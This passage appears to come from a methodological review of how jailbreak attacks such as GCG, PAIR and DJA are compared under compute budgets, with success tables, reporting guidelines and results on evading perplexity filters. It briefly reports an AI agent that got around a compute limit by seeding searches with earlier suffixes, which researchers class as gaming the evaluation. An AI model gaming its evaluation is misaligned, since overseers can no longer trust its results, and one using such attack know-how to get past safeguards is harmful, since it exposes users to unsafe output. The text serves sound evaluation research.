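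GCG and COLD-Attack use different amounts of compute for the same number of steps. In the experiment by Xiu and colleagues, which capped every method at 300 steps, running the baselines on the test set took 1.7 hours for COLD-Attack, 14.7 for I-GCG, 16.1 for GCG and 23.2 for AdvPrefix. Running time is only a rough measure of compute, but differences in code could not plausibly explain the whole gap.

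The step count excludes some work. DJA samples responses in each round, and GPT-4o scores each one on five scales, with a separate prompt for each scale. Scoring 30 responses can take 150 judge calls for every ten counted steps.

A low cap also favours methods that make their progress early. DJA succeeded on more than 80% of the test requests within two rounds and had almost levelled off by the sixth round (60 steps). A cap of 300 steps was therefore ample for DJA, but GCG's success rate in JailTrickBench was still rising steeply between 300 and 600 steps.

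A metric that subtracts points for each step has the same problem with units. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports both the plain success rate and one discounted by the number of steps. GCG loses 7.0 to 8.7 points and PAIR loses more, while PAP, which rewrites a request persuasively in a single step, loses nothing. The paper attributes PAIR's larger loss to its iterations requiring more resources than GCG's. But a GCG step takes more compute than a PAIR step. By the accounting in *Risk Under Pressure*, a GCG step with only 128 candidates makes the target model process about 13,000 tokens, while a PAIR step has its three models process a few thousand in total. With the default 512 candidates, the GCG figure would be about 50,000.

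Counting calls to the target is more reasonable for attacks that only send prompts and read replies. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares such attacks under a shared budget of target calls, because a shared dataset and judge do not equalize the resources that each attack uses. Even then, two attacks can send the same number of queries after very different amounts of searching. In the tests for *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, for example, GCG and I-GCG each get five suffixes. I-GCG's were made separately for each harmful goal. GCG's were apparently meant for use on every goal, with two taken from the original GCG repository, one made on Vicuna-7B and two made on Llama-2-7B.

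### Matching GCG to the stronger attack

The prompt-injection audit by Yang and colleagues shows how to control for extra steps. They ran plain GCG at both the default 500 steps and the stronger attack's step count, and the stronger attack kept most of its advantage when the step counts matched.

Matching steps works here because both attacks take the same kind of step on models of the same size, so the same number of steps takes roughly the same compute. Matching them sample by sample also gives GCG more steps on the samples that were hard for the stronger attack. Running GCG with both the default and the matched number of steps shows how much of the margin comes from extra steps alone.

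They also give every success rate a Wilson interval, which suits small samples with extreme results. When an attack fails on all 50 samples, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true success rate were certainly 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%.

Some controls give GCG more steps but keep the default suffix length, number of candidates and initialization. This separates the effect of the new idea from the effect of a longer run, but gives little evidence of how well a tuned GCG would have done.

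### Plotting success against compute

A researcher who reports success at every budget does not have to choose a cap. *Risk Under Pressure* does this with curves of attack success against FLOPs. For each step limit $\lambda$, the horizontal axis shows the average compute spent per request:

$$\bar C(\lambda) = \frac{S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_N}{N}, \qquad S_i = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{k_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of requests, $S_i$ is the compute spent on request $i$, and $c_t$ is the compute used by step $t$. The number of steps $k_i$ equals $\lambda$, unless the attack breaks request $i$ sooner and stops. The vertical axis shows the share of requests broken within $\lambda$ steps. Two numbers summarize each curve: the compute at which success first reaches 50%, and the average success gained per unit of compute.

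The researchers ran GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which picks from eight ready-made ways of disguising a request, with ten random seeds each. These are some of the results on HarmBench, with compute in TFLOPs ($10^{12}$ FLOPs):

| Model | Compute to 50% success: GCG | PAIR | JailBroken | Success within 10 steps: GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
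| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 | 39 | 23 | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | never | 31 | 21 | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Tulu3-8B (final version) | 504 | 72 | 26 | 54% | 79% | 90% |

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, JailBroken and GCG have identical success rates, but JailBroken needs less than half as much compute. Results can also reverse as the budget grows. PAIR did better against a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B than against the ordinary version at small budgets and worse at larger ones, so a paper that tested only one budget could have reported either result.

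These curves stop far too early to be a fair test of GCG, though. GCG had at most 10 steps with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 evaluations, and a default run uses roughly 200 times as much compute. The table shows that PAIR and JailBroken are better choices for an attacker with very little compute, but not how well GCG does after 500 steps or whether it overtakes them.

The absolute figures also look rough. By the paper's formula, one call to its 8-billion-parameter judge, which reads about 2,000 tokens, uses about 32 TFLOPs, but several totals in the table are smaller. If the totals leave out part of the judging, the true relative gap between GCG and the other attacks is probably narrower.

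The design is sound, and extending the horizontal axis to the default budget would fix its main weakness for this purpose. Researchers could also plot several GCG configurations on the same axes, so that readers could compare a new method with the best GCG configuration at each budget. Small batches might perform best at low budgets and long suffixes at high ones.

### Tuning on separate requests and models

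Panfilov and colleagues answer the overfitting objection by testing the tuned settings on new targets and four other models. They also limit tuning to 100 trials per method, which answers the objection that tuning never ends, because a fair comparison depends more on equal effort than on the best possible settings.

Their experiment on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, shows how misleading a single development request can be. These are the losses on the one request used for development and the success rates on 40 others:

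| Attack | Loss on the development request | Success on 40 new requests |
|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 30% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 48% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 40% |
| Agent's attack, second run | 0.13 | 80% |
| Agent's attack, first run | 0.30 | 75% |

Of the five attacks, TAO has the lowest loss on the development request but the lowest success rate on the new ones, so a group that chose by loss on the development request would have picked the least successful attack. The two agent-designed attacks have the highest losses and the highest success rates.

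A good starting suffix can be a legitimate part of an attack, but the budget should include the search that produced it. Late in the first run, the agent began starting each search from the best suffix of the previous one, which let it get around the compute limit. This cut the loss on the development request to 0.03 but did not help on the new requests, and the researchers class it as gaming the evaluation. Published attacks use prepared suffixes too. In the second stage of a contest, *Boosting Jailbreak Transferability for Large Language Models* had to limit its runs to 100 steps with a batch of 32, about 1% of GCG's default budget, but its attack started from suffixes found in the first stage, when the limits were looser.

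### What to report about the GCG baseline

A paper that compares a new attack with GCG should give the following details, for both methods where they apply:

- The steps, candidates tested per step, suffix length, top-k and total compute. Without them, a run with a tenth of the usual budget can pass as "default GCG".
- The code, chat template, system prompt and target string. A missing space token or a different system message can move GCG's score by tens of points.
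- The number of configurations tried for each method, and the requests and models used to choose among them. This exposes one-sided tuning and tuning on the test set.
- Success at several budgets, up to the point where GCG stops improving. This exposes a cap that suits only the new method.
- Anything prepared in advance or left out of the step count, such as starting suffixes, prompt templates, helper models and judge calls.
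- The stopping rule, the judge, and the number of responses judged per request. These expose runs that stopped on a false success, and methods that had more chances to score.
- The number of runs per request, with the outcome of each run and an interval for the success rate. This shows whether the margin could be luck.

A group that lacks the resources to tune GCG can still provide all of these, but it should describe its margin as a lead over one stated configuration.

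### Claims that do not need a tuned baseline

An attack that needs no gradients, such as PAIR, is useful even if tuned GCG has a higher success rate on open models, because it can target models whose weights are private.

An attack can also be useful because it takes little compute. A developer who tests every new version of a model may prefer a method that finds most weaknesses in minutes to one that finds more in days. A claim of this kind needs a fair comparison of total compute, including preparation, with GCG set up for speed. GCG with 64 candidates per step runs several times faster than with 512 and may be nearly as effective.

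Readable prompts are useful because they can pass a perplexity filter. When Xiu and colleagues added such a filter to Llama-3, the success rates of GCG, I-GCG and AdvPrefix all fell to 0%, while COLD-Attack, the only baseline that rewards fluent text, kept 26% and DJA kept 87%. A result like this supports the claim that an attack's prompts read naturally, regardless of how well GCG does without the filter. To claim that the attack is the best against a filter, researchers would have to let GCG adapt too. In a test by Boreiko and colleagues, restricting GCG's choice of tokens restored most of its success.
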